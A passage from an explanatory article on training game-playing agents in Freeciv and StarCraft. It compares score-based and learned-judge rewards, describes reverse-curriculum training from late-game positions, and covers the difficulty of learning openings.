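| Current score | 4.87 | 23.29 | 3.5% |
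| Final score | 2.87 | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Current score, then judge | 5.21 | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Judge | 2.77 | 21.30 | 9.7% |

The best three agents finished within 0.14 points of each other, so the judge made practically no difference to the strength of the final agent. The combined rewards produced the largest gains in the last phase, but the agents trained on them started that phase from the agent trained with the judge, which seems to have been weaker over a full game than the agent trained on the final score. The judge alone gave the worst result. Training helped far more than the choice of reward, since the untrained model scored 7.4 and the best of five prompting methods scored 13.2.

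For the opening, the combined agents learned from the current or final score because the judge was too inaccurate. The experiment therefore supports using learned judges in the middle of a long game, but it doesn't show that they can help an agent learn how to open.

### Training from the end of the game backwards

Every agent in the Freeciv study practised late positions first, a method called a reverse curriculum. With only 20 turns left, a decision affects the result soon, and there is less later play to add noise. When the agent moves on to earlier positions, it already knows how to play the rest of the game.

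This could help with openings that work only if the agent plays well afterwards. In the earlier example, the economic opening was better only for an agent that spends its minerals well. An agent that has first practised spending from positions with many workers might already do so, in which case building workers would be the right choice from its first full game. The value of each opening would also be steadier during training, because the agent's later play would change less.

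The Freeciv agents kept their late-game skill when they moved on to full games. Afterwards, the agents trained with combined rewards scored between 51.8 and 59.6 on the test with 80 turns left, compared with 40.7 for the untrained model. Every agent trained in the same order, so the study doesn't show how much the order helped.

The opening is still the last and hardest part to learn, because the agent faces the full delay between its moves and the reward. The last Freeciv phase had only 768 games. A StarCraft agent would need many times that number to tell two nearly equal openings apart, even if it already played the late game perfectly.

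The saved positions also determine what the agent learns. If they come from players who never built a third base, the agent won't practise spending the income from three bases and may undervalue openings that lead to them. Human replays could supply a wider range of positions. But in StarCraft, an agent that starts at minute eight has no memory of what it scouted at minute five, so it would need that information along with the position.
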